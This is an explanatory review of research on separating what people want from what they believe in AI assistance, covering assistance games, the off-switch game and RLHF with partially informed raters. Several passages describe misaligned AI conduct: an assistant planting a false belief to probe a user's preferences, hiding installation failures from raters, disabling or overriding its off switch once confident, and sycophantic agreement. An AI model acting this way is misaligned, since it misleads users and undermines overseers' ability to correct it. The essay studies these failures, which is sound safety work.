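A mistaken belief can make a person's wants easier to infer if the observer knows about the belief. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole with rewards on either side of it. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from that choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

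### Inferring a person's beliefs in experiments

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) inferred what people believed about a set of controls. Like the tennis study, its method begins with tasks whose goals are known. It assumes that people choose well given how they think the controls work, and searches for the version of the controls under which their actions make the most sense. One task is not enough, because an observer could explain any action by supposing the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. Tasks with different goals rule out that explanation, since the same button can't lead straight to all of them.

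In simulations, the researchers knew the false beliefs because they had programmed them into the simulated users. One user steered a point around a screen as if it had no inertia, and the method identified this mistake. In another test, the users had their direction buttons mixed up. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed they understood the buttons, failed to learn what they wanted. It succeeded when it used the beliefs the method had inferred from other tasks. An algorithm that estimated wants and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

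Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. The players flew as though the game ran more slowly than it did. Each player flew 45 rounds with help from software and 45 without. In the assisted rounds, the software worked out where the player expected each command to take the craft, and chose the command that would really take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

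This is good evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it, because nobody measured their beliefs independently. Assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believed about gravity. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The inferred model was the same for every player, so the study provides little evidence that the method can detect one person's particular misconception.

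Inferring wants and beliefs together is easier when both can vary in only a few ways. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal looking for food in two boxes. Food came and went at random, and a coloured light gave an unreliable hint about whether a box was full. The animal had six numbers wrong, including how often food appears in the first box, which it put at 0.20 per step instead of 0.15. It also had its own costs for travelling and for opening a box. The researchers recovered both its beliefs and its costs from its actions and what it had seen. But they knew the structure of the task, the animal reasoned exactly as their model assumed, and they had only a handful of numbers to find, while the general problem has hundreds.

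People seem to make such joint inferences easily. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed participants animations of a hungry student on a campus where three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) might park in two spots, one of them hidden behind a building. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers tend to conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although it never appears.

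The detour makes this possible. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second. Participants' ratings of the student's beliefs and desires closely matched the estimates of a model that inferred both at once. The model relied on two strong assumptions, that the student took efficient routes and that what the student could see from each point was known. Both are reasonable for someone walking to lunch.

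Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tried a similar inference with beliefs they could verify. They had 102 people steer a character past a virtual robot to one of three goals. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased the player. Before each set of trials, the researchers told participants how the robot would move, gave them a practice round, and made them repeat the instructions until they could predict its next step. The participants' moves carried information about which kind of robot they expected, but the inference was noisy.

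### Asking about beliefs

Brooks and Szafir looked for beliefs in people's movements partly because they consider direct questions intrusive and potentially inefficient. That concern is reasonable for a robot that someone walks past in a corridor, but an assistant already in conversation with its user can ask with much less intrusion and effort. If the second walker says that rain is 40% likely and still takes the umbrella, getting wet must score below −2.5, assuming the other scores are right, so the second walker can't have the first walker's tastes.

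Economists often pay people for accurate forecasts to encourage careful answers, but the payment can mix people's wants back into their stated beliefs. Suppose the payment falls with the square of the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The person who thinks rain is 50% likely but values money twice as much in rain does best by saying two-thirds, because a good forecast is worth more to them on a wet day. Asking without payment avoids this distortion, though it relies on people knowing and reporting what they think. For example, a travel assistant can ask which flight its user believes is faster, then look up whether that is true.

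## Do assistance games keep the two apart?

In an *assistance game*, such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine has to learn what a human wants while helping them. The game represents the human's wants, θ, separately from the state of the world, s. But the machine learns about θ from the human's actions, and what it should infer from them depends on what the human knew at the time.

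Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit an early version of the assistance game to Fern and colleagues, whose hidden-goal models treat the user as part of the environment and the user's goal as an unobserved part of the state. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the human is a second player. Both players see the state s, but only the human knows the reward parameters θ. In each round, the human chooses an action h, the machine chooses an action m, and both receive the reward R(s, h, m; θ).

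Making the human a player matters because they can then choose actions that teach the robot what they want. In the paper's office-supplies example, a person makes two items, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. A robot that assumed people always work as if alone would conclude only that θ is above 0.5, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that interprets this choice as near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50.

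The machine updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. After the human does h in state s:

P(θ | h, s) ∝ P(h | s, θ) · P(θ | s)

The machine's model of the human is P(h | s, θ), the probability that someone with wants θ would do h in state s. The work on inferring wants from behaviour showed that behaviour alone cannot supply this model. In the original game the model can be fairly simple, because both players see the whole state. The machine is unsure what the human wants and what will happen next, but it knows the current state and knows that the human does too.

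Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study the more realistic case in which each player sees only part of the world. The machine then needs a joint belief over s and θ, and its model of the human has to cover what the human saw. For a single step:

P(h | s, θ) = Σₒ P(o | s) · π(h | o, θ)

Here o is something the human might have seen, and π is how someone with wants θ responds to it.

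Suppose a travel assistant thinks its user is equally likely to be someone who must leave tonight or someone who would like to leave tonight if the fare is low. The fare is £400. If the user has seen it, someone who must leave would ask for the flight with probability 0.9, and someone who would only like to leave would ask with probability 0.1. A request should then make the assistant 90% sure that the user must leave tonight. If the user hasn't seen the fare, both kinds of user would ask with probability 0.9, so a request should leave the assistant at 50%. If the user is equally likely to have seen the fare or not, the assistant should be 64% sure. An assistant that misjudges whether the user has seen the fare will therefore also misjudge how likely it is that the user must leave tonight.

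The separation of s and θ also disappears once the machine starts to plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, in which the hidden state is the pair (s, θ). With 10 world states and 5 possible sets of wants, there are 50 hidden states, and the planner treats θ as one more hidden fact. θ still differs from s in that no action can change it and the human is sure of it.

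### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use a very small assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game* to ask when a machine would let a human switch it off. The machine is considering one action, worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or defer by announcing its plan and waiting. If it defers, the human, who knows U, either allows the action or switches the machine off.

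Suppose the machine thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because a well-informed human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The paper proves that deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. Deferring helps because the machine gets information about U from the human's decision and loses nothing by waiting for it.

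If the human misjudges with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. This falls to 2, the value of acting, at e = 0.4, so the machine does better to act when e is higher. If the action is good with probability p, and p is at least a half, deferring is better when e < 1 − p. The machine should therefore defer when the human is less likely to be wrong than the machine's own best guess. A machine that is certain of U will defer only to a human who never errs. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a machine that estimates the human's utilities from a signal. If the human is not fully rational, the machine keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

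People probably err less when more is at stake, so the 2016 paper sets the chance that the human allows the action at 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a higher β makes the human's choices noisier. With β = 5, the human misjudges an action worth ±10 about 12% of the time and one worth ±1 about 45% of the time.

A designer can't get a safe machine just by making it as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

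### What "stop" tells the machine

U, the action's value to the human, is a single number that depends on both what the human wants and what the action would do. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows how easily uncertainty about the first can be treated as uncertainty about the world. It uses the Harsanyi transformation, a standard way to model a player's uncertainty about the game as uncertainty about a random draw by "Nature". Here Nature draws U, so the machine's uncertainty about a person's preferences becomes uncertainty about a chance event.

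Suppose the travel assistant is about to book the evening flight and the user says "stop". The user may want to fly tomorrow, or may have just heard that a storm has closed the airport. The assistant should stop either way, but in the first case it should look at tomorrow's flights, and in the second it should look for another way to leave tonight. An assistant that only lowers its estimate of U has no basis for choosing between these searches. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges in a footnote that "stop" can report a fact. Even a machine that knew the human's utility function exactly might need an off switch, because the human might know something that makes the plan disastrous.

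Deferring was worth 6 only because the human could tell a good action from a bad one. Suppose instead that whether the action is worth +10 or −10 depends on something only the machine can look up, such as whether a cheap ticket is valid for the user's route. The user knows only the odds, so their best reply is "go ahead", and deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. Looking it up first is worth 6. If the machine has already looked it up and found the ticket valid, asking a user who wrongly refuses one time in ten lowers the value from 10 to 9.

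### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Usually each side has some of the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

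| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 agrees, so the average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best plan is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. An assistant that shares the user's goals will therefore sometimes act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

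Both players in this example know what the user wants. In the original off-switch game, the hidden variable stood for the human's preferences. Garber and colleagues replace it with a general state that can include preferences, facts or both, and their results depend on what each player can observe. If one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make the decision alone.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant does best to ask every time if the user sees only the first digit. If the user sees the full number, the assistant does best to run one type of code without asking. This is because a user who knows the assistant's plan can infer from being asked which type of code the assistant has, and a better-informed user can make more use of that hint.

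The assistant can fix this by telling the user which code it has. The user can then decide correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the human, although being able to pass on only part of it can make the assistant defer less. Their model assumes that asking has no drawbacks and that the human is rational. Still, "This code only works on version 2.0. Shall I run it?" seems a much better question than "Shall I run it?"

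Emmons and colleagues found that such an assistant can also have reason to limit what the human sees. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would affect the world and the reward in the same way but tell the human more. In one example, a user lists the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software, and it can communicate only by hiding entries. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. A user who knows this policy can infer that the versions still listed are compatible, which they could not learn from the full list.

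In another, less benign example, the assistant misrepresents a fact to learn what the user wants. A user is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose on the user's behalf between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors, and doesn't know which the user prefers. So it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches what the user picks. The assistant can infer the user's preference from this choice because it knows what the user believes, having created the false belief itself. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant doesn't need such tricks if both sides can send messages freely, but note that real messages take time and people can misread them.

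Hiding information can also help a user who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better option. The user picks the better option more reliably when the expected gap is larger. With the paper's settings, the user's choice is worth 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the full page. This small gain depends entirely on the model of human error.

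The same framework can reward openness. In another example, an assistant installs CUDA with a 50% chance of success, and error logging is off. Running an experiment gives a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, so a user who can't tell which happened should not run it. The assistant does best by switching logging on, which raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5. Its reward depends on whether the installation worked, so it gains nothing by hiding a failure.

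### Playing the game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Most assistance games solved in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of Minecraft. The human has the plan of a house. The assistant sees the building site and the human's moves but not the plan, so the plan is θ and the site is s. The site has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or broken and lose 1 point for each mistake.

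An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned not to place them. Even with extra help, it built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that it was struggling to learn both what the human wanted and how to act on it at the same time from a noisy reward.

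AssistanceZero learns them separately. Its neural network reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

- the probability of choosing each possible action;
- the total reward to expect from here on;
- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house;
- the probability of each possible next move by the human.

The assistant plans by tree search, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does, simulating sequences of moves and favouring those that turn out well. AlphaZero is given the rules of chess, so it can work out where a move leads and who has won. The building assistant can't do this, because the reward depends on the hidden plan and the next state depends on what the human does. It uses the third output to estimate rewards and the fourth to predict the human's actions. With rewards of +1 and −1, placing a block has a positive immediate reward on average only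 if the probability that it belongs there is above 50%.

Training took place in simulation, where the program has access to the plan and can train the third output on the right answer. For most things people ask of an assistant, nobody has the right answer to train on.

The simulation also needed a model of the human, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Models that chose moves to maximize reward predicted real people's moves poorly and built too fast. One finished 82% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted moves well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 26% in three minutes.

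AssistanceZero built about 26% of each house with this simulated human and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated a human expert built 3% and barely reduced the human's actions. Real participants then built the same house alone and with different assistants, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that when they broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero would break others like it.

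This is strong evidence that a machine can maintain a useful estimate of a very complicated goal. It doesn't test whether the machine can keep wants apart from beliefs, because the facts were plainly visible, so breaking a block was nearly always evidence about the participant's plan. On a real building site, by contrast, someone might remove a brick because they wrongly think it is cracked.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train language models in the same way. One model would play a user whose task is hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the task could be to pass a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user. The assistant would then be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user had not noticed.

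### Two results from July 2026

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. In each round the human sees θ and acts, and the assistant responds having seen only the action. With 10 possible values of θ and 4 actions for each player, there are about 268 million pairs of strategies, but the methods don't have to search through them all. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of computational problem that most experts think are different turn out to be the same.

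The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. Making the remaining shortfall ten times smaller takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the two players agree on a code beforehand. The assistant also learns the reward after every round, but real users seldom report it. θ can change between rounds, but only on a schedule fixed in advance, so the assistant cannot influence it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe θ both as a preference and as a "latent state of the world", and the mathematics works for either as long as the human can see θ and the assistant cannot.

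Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which the human can reveal the goal in a single move without losing any reward. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot will each add one. The first possible shape needs both new blocks beside the stack, and the second needs one beside it and one on top.

Suppose the human wants the first shape and the robot initially gives it a probability of b. The human puts a block beside the stack. A literal-minded robot reasons that someone who wanted the first shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the second would do it half the time. Its belief in the first shape rises to 2b / (1 + b). If b is below one third, the new belief is still below a half, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape, and the human has no move that prevents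 this.

A robot reasons differently if it expects the human to teach it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by starting on top, so the robot concludes that a block at the side means the first shape. If the human reasons in the same way, the two always build the right shape.

This works only if the robot is right that the human is teaching. Suppose b is 0.2 and the human places blocks without thinking about the robot. The literal robot fails whenever the human wants the first shape, which is 20% of the time. The robot that expects teaching fails when someone who wants the second shape happens to start at the side, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot still gives people more control, since there is always a move that gets them what they want. That helps regular users, who can learn the code, more than first-time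 users.

### What happens when the machine has finished learning?

If a machine defers because it is unsure what people want, it may stop deferring once it is sure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes MIRI's dispute with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which has produced much of the work on assistance games. In the off-switch example, a machine that is 99% sure its action is good will override any human who misjudges more than 1% of the time.

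*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human's decision is the only source of information about U. The paper warns in its conclusion that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch before it is sure about U, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

The usual reply is that a machine that has learned what people want no longer needs correcting. A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a discussion on LessWrong, accepts that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is something left to learn, but does not find the objection compelling. The distinction between wants and facts supports another reply, that a machine that knows θ perfectly still has reason to stop when the human may know a fact it doesn't, such as the storm at the airport. This reason weakens as machines come to observe more than people do, and neither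 reply helps if the machine is confident but wrong.

### What if the prior or the model of the human is wrong?

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a hypothetical machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour but not about the paperclips. Asking questions can only help a machine choose among possibilities it already considers.

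Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical example. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. That is at least 2 whatever θ is, which is always more than the safe action's 1, so no instruction can change the faulty machine's choice. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, the human loses 50. These losses lower the human's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the 2 the human can gain at best.

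An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it. If the human's orders lead the machine to infer correctly that θ is 1, it still expects to gain 54 by carrying on, because it attaches the wrong rewards to that value.

Carey compares this with a machine hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The human can then order the safe action and switch the machine off if it does something else. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the machine works and 0 in the rest, averaging 0.9. The protection fails if the machine can bypass the part of the task where the switch works. Carey still argues that relying on one small, verified component is safer than relying on an entire prior and reward function being right. In *The Off-Switch Game*, whether the machine defers depends on its beliefs, but an off switch is most needed when those beliefs are wrong.

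A broader prior would help, but Carey points out that reasoning about everything that might matter is computationally infeasible. Hadfield-Menell (2021), one of the inventors of these games, shows in the thesis *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can keep making bad choices indefinitely, however much it learns.

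The model of the human can be wrong too. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred rewards become unreliable. They note that human behaviour is much more complex than any of these models. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), errors in the model of the human can make the inferred reward badly wrong, although a more accurate model reduces the error in the reward.

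False beliefs are especially hard to handle because most models treat human mistakes as random. Suppose an assistant starts at even odds and assumes that each answer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. After three identical answers, it will be about 99.9% sure they are right. But a user who wrongly believes the evening flight is direct will give the same answer all three times for the same reason. The assistant should count these as roughly one answer and check the timetable.

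### What if there is no reward function to find?

Assistance games assume that θ exists. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) denies this, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no single utility function can rank every outcome. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues from impossibility theorems in ethics that an advanced AI should not have a utility function.

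One response is for the machine to keep several incomparable objectives and act without asking a human only when they agree. Spizzirri objects that the machine must still do something when they conflict, and that referring every conflict to a human doesn't scale. This is a serious problem for a system running a hospital but a smaller one for a travel assistant, which can ask its user whether a shorter journey is worth £80. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people supervise.

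Even simple requests can come from someone who hasn't made up their mind. A user who asks for "a later flight" may have no preference between tonight and tomorrow until they see the fares. In that case, there is no θ yet for the assistant to discover. A designer could model the user as someone who will form a preference after seeing the options, but the preference would then be part of the changing state s, which the assistant's actions can affect. Which flight the assistant shows first might determine which one the user prefers.

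## What does a reward model learn when raters are wrong about the facts?

A reward model learns how good an output looks to raters. If they misjudge what happened, the output can look better or worse to them than it is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did. This is common. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to search the web and then clicks a thumbs-up has seen the answer, but usually not the pages it was based on.

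In their model, the system passes through a sequence of states s, and the rater sees observations o, such as a log file. From these the rater forms a belief B(s | o), a probability for each sequence that might have happened. The *return* G(s) is the total reward the sequence is worth to the rater. The rater scores what they see by its expected return:

(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

The chance that a rater prefers one set of observations to another then follows the Bradley-Terry model, with these expected returns as the scores. Developers can learn only B·G from the comparisons, not G itself, however many they collect. Similarly, in Savage's theory, bets reveal only the products of probability and utility. Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters saw everything, so it treats B·G as if it were G.

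Suppose an assistant installs some software, and the rater sees only the log. A success is worth 10, and a hidden failure, in which the assistant suppresses the error message, is worth −5. The rater believes that a clean log means success with probability 0.9 and a hidden failure with probability 0.1. The rater therefore gives every clean log a score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, even when the installation failed.

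### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Suppose the assistant can also report a failure, which is worth −4 because the user can then fix the problem, or prove a success with a long log, which is worth 9 because the log is tedious to read. The rater judges both correctly.

| What happened | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Success, clean log | 10 | 8.5 |
| Success, long log | 9 | 9 |
| Failure, reported | −4 | −4 |
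| Failure, hidden | −5 | 8.5 |

Clean logs after successes and honest reports of failures serve the user best. An assistant that maximises ratings will instead write long logs after successes and hide its failures. If half of all installations fail, this change in behaviour lowers the average true value from 3 to 2 and raises the average rating from 2.25 to 8.75.

Lang and colleagues define both faults by comparing a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, on average, raters overestimate it by more than the reference policy and it earns higher ratings. It shows *overjustification* if, on average, raters underestimate it by less than the reference policy but its true return is lower. A policy can meet either definition without any intention to mislead. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly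 hour with an advisor describing last week's work. The advisor is very well informed, but they have no time left to plan what comes next.

They prove that a policy that is optimal for ratings but not for true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with a reference policy that is optimal for true return but not for ratings. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. A policy's average rating minus its average return equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The policy that is best for ratings has a higher rating and a lower return than the reference, so this difference must be larger. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification. Both happen in the invented example. The result also covers methods that train directly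 on comparisons.

The argument treats the rater's beliefs as fixed. After training, every clean log in the example hides a failure. A rater who noticed this would rate clean logs at −5, so hiding failures would stop working. Lang and colleagues show that ratings are right on average if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly, but these conditions are hard to meet when the model changes during training.

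### What if developers know the raters' beliefs?

A developer who knew B could try to work backwards from B·G to G. In the invented example, the rating of 8.5 fits many pairs of values:

| Value of success | Value of hidden failure | Rating of a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 13 | 8.5 |

Under the last pair, the assistant should prefer to fail and hide the failure. The developer cannot rule out this pair from ratings of clean logs, even knowing that raters are exactly 90% confident in them. In general, a change to G that averages to zero under every belief the rater might form does not affect any of the comparisons. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the set of all such changes that a reward function could produce.

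Another kind of log can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a rater who sees it thinks success and hidden failure are equally likely. The rater would score it 2.5 if the first pair of values is right, 6.5 if the second is, and 10.5 if the third is. Comparisons between the two kinds of log would therefore show which pair is correct.

The researchers tried this correction in two small simulations, with a program acting as the rater. In one, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, with or without suppressing error messages. In the other, it installs Python and can then try to install NumPy. A successful NumPy install logs nothing unless the agent asks for a long log, which the user dislikes. One version of training assumed that the rater saw everything, and the other used the rater's actual beliefs.

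| Task | Chance of success | What the rater suspects if the log is silent about the second step | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | hidden failure, 50% | suppresses errors | suppresses errors |
| CUDA | 10% | hidden failure, 90% | tries to install | stops after the drivers (optimal) |
| NumPy | 50% | quiet success, 90% | skips NumPy | installs quietly (optimal) |
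| NumPy | 50% | quiet success, 10% | installs with a long log | installs quietly (optimal) |

Ordinary RLHF found the optimal policy in none of the four settings, while modelling the rater's beliefs found it in three. The second row shows how a rater's suspicion can do harm. Trying to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average and stopping is worth 1, but the rater scores stopping at −4.4 because it looks like a hidden failure. So the agent tries the installation where the rater can see it, even though it will probably fail.

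The failure in the first row comes from the remaining ambiguity. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so ratings determine only an average of the values of those two outcomes. A reward function that fits every comparison can still give success with suppressed errors an arbitrarily high value. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck. Only the NumPy results follow from the theory, because there every reward function that scores each state separately and fits every comparison gives the same returns, up to an added constant.

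Developers will never know B exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B causes an error in G at most proportional to it, though the multiplier can be large. In the invented example, the rater scores the clean log 6 points higher than the log that leaves the rater evenly split. Dividing by the difference in belief, 0.9 − 0.5, gives the correct gap of 15 between success and hidden failure. A developer who mistakes the 0.5 for 0.48 will get 14.3, only slightly below the correct gap.

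But suppose the second log makes the rater 88% confident of success, so the two ratings differ by only 0.3. A developer who mistakes the 0.88 for 0.86 will calculate a gap of 7.5, while one who mistakes it for 0.92 will calculate −15 and conclude that hidden failures are better than successes. So the theorem is reassuring only if raters' beliefs differ clearly from one observation to another.

People also don't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. In the follow-up paper *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead describe beliefs about a few features that matter to the rater. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that a rater believed the hand was holding the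 ball, they can treat the approval as approval of holding the ball and train the robot to do that.

Lang and Forré also prove that the model of the rater's beliefs needn't be exact, as long as it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true beliefs allow and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network, but have not tried it. A more direct remedy is to show raters the outcomes before they judge.

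### Do language models learn to mislead raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people. They used RLHF to train one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Then 45 people judged whether outputs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

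Training barely improved the outputs but made people worse at judging them. With a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the judges' error rate on the story questions rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of wrong programs accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so people relied on a few simple tests, which faulty programs often passed.

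Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code for the story experiment and found a serious flaw: the reward model never saw the story. The model answering the questions saw a version so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. That model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward answers for sounding correct. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied full stories and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training does so.

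That doubt seems right. A reward model that isn't given the story is an extreme version of Lang and colleagues' rater, and their theory predicts that a system trained on its scores will learn to look right. The effect should be smaller when developers take care over what their raters and reward models are shown, though the study gives little idea how much smaller.

### Agreeing with the user

An assistant can easily look right by agreeing with the user. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user writes, "I think the evening flight is direct. Should I book it?" The user has stated a belief about the timetable and wants advice. If the assistant confirms that the flight is direct because the user would like to hear it, it is treating that belief as a wish to be satisfied.

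In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a rater preferred, although raters also favoured truthful replies. They then tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The agreeing reply usually scored below a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

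Crowdworkers also chose the reply that agreed with the user's misconception more often as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up, so many of their errors were probably factual mistakes made after reading a persuasive argument, rather than signs that they preferred agreement.

Reward models still have a bias toward replies that agree with a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) used public reward models to score replies to many prompts containing a false belief, with 64 replies per prompt that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions they had judged correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models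 switched to it between 11.7% and 86.9% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

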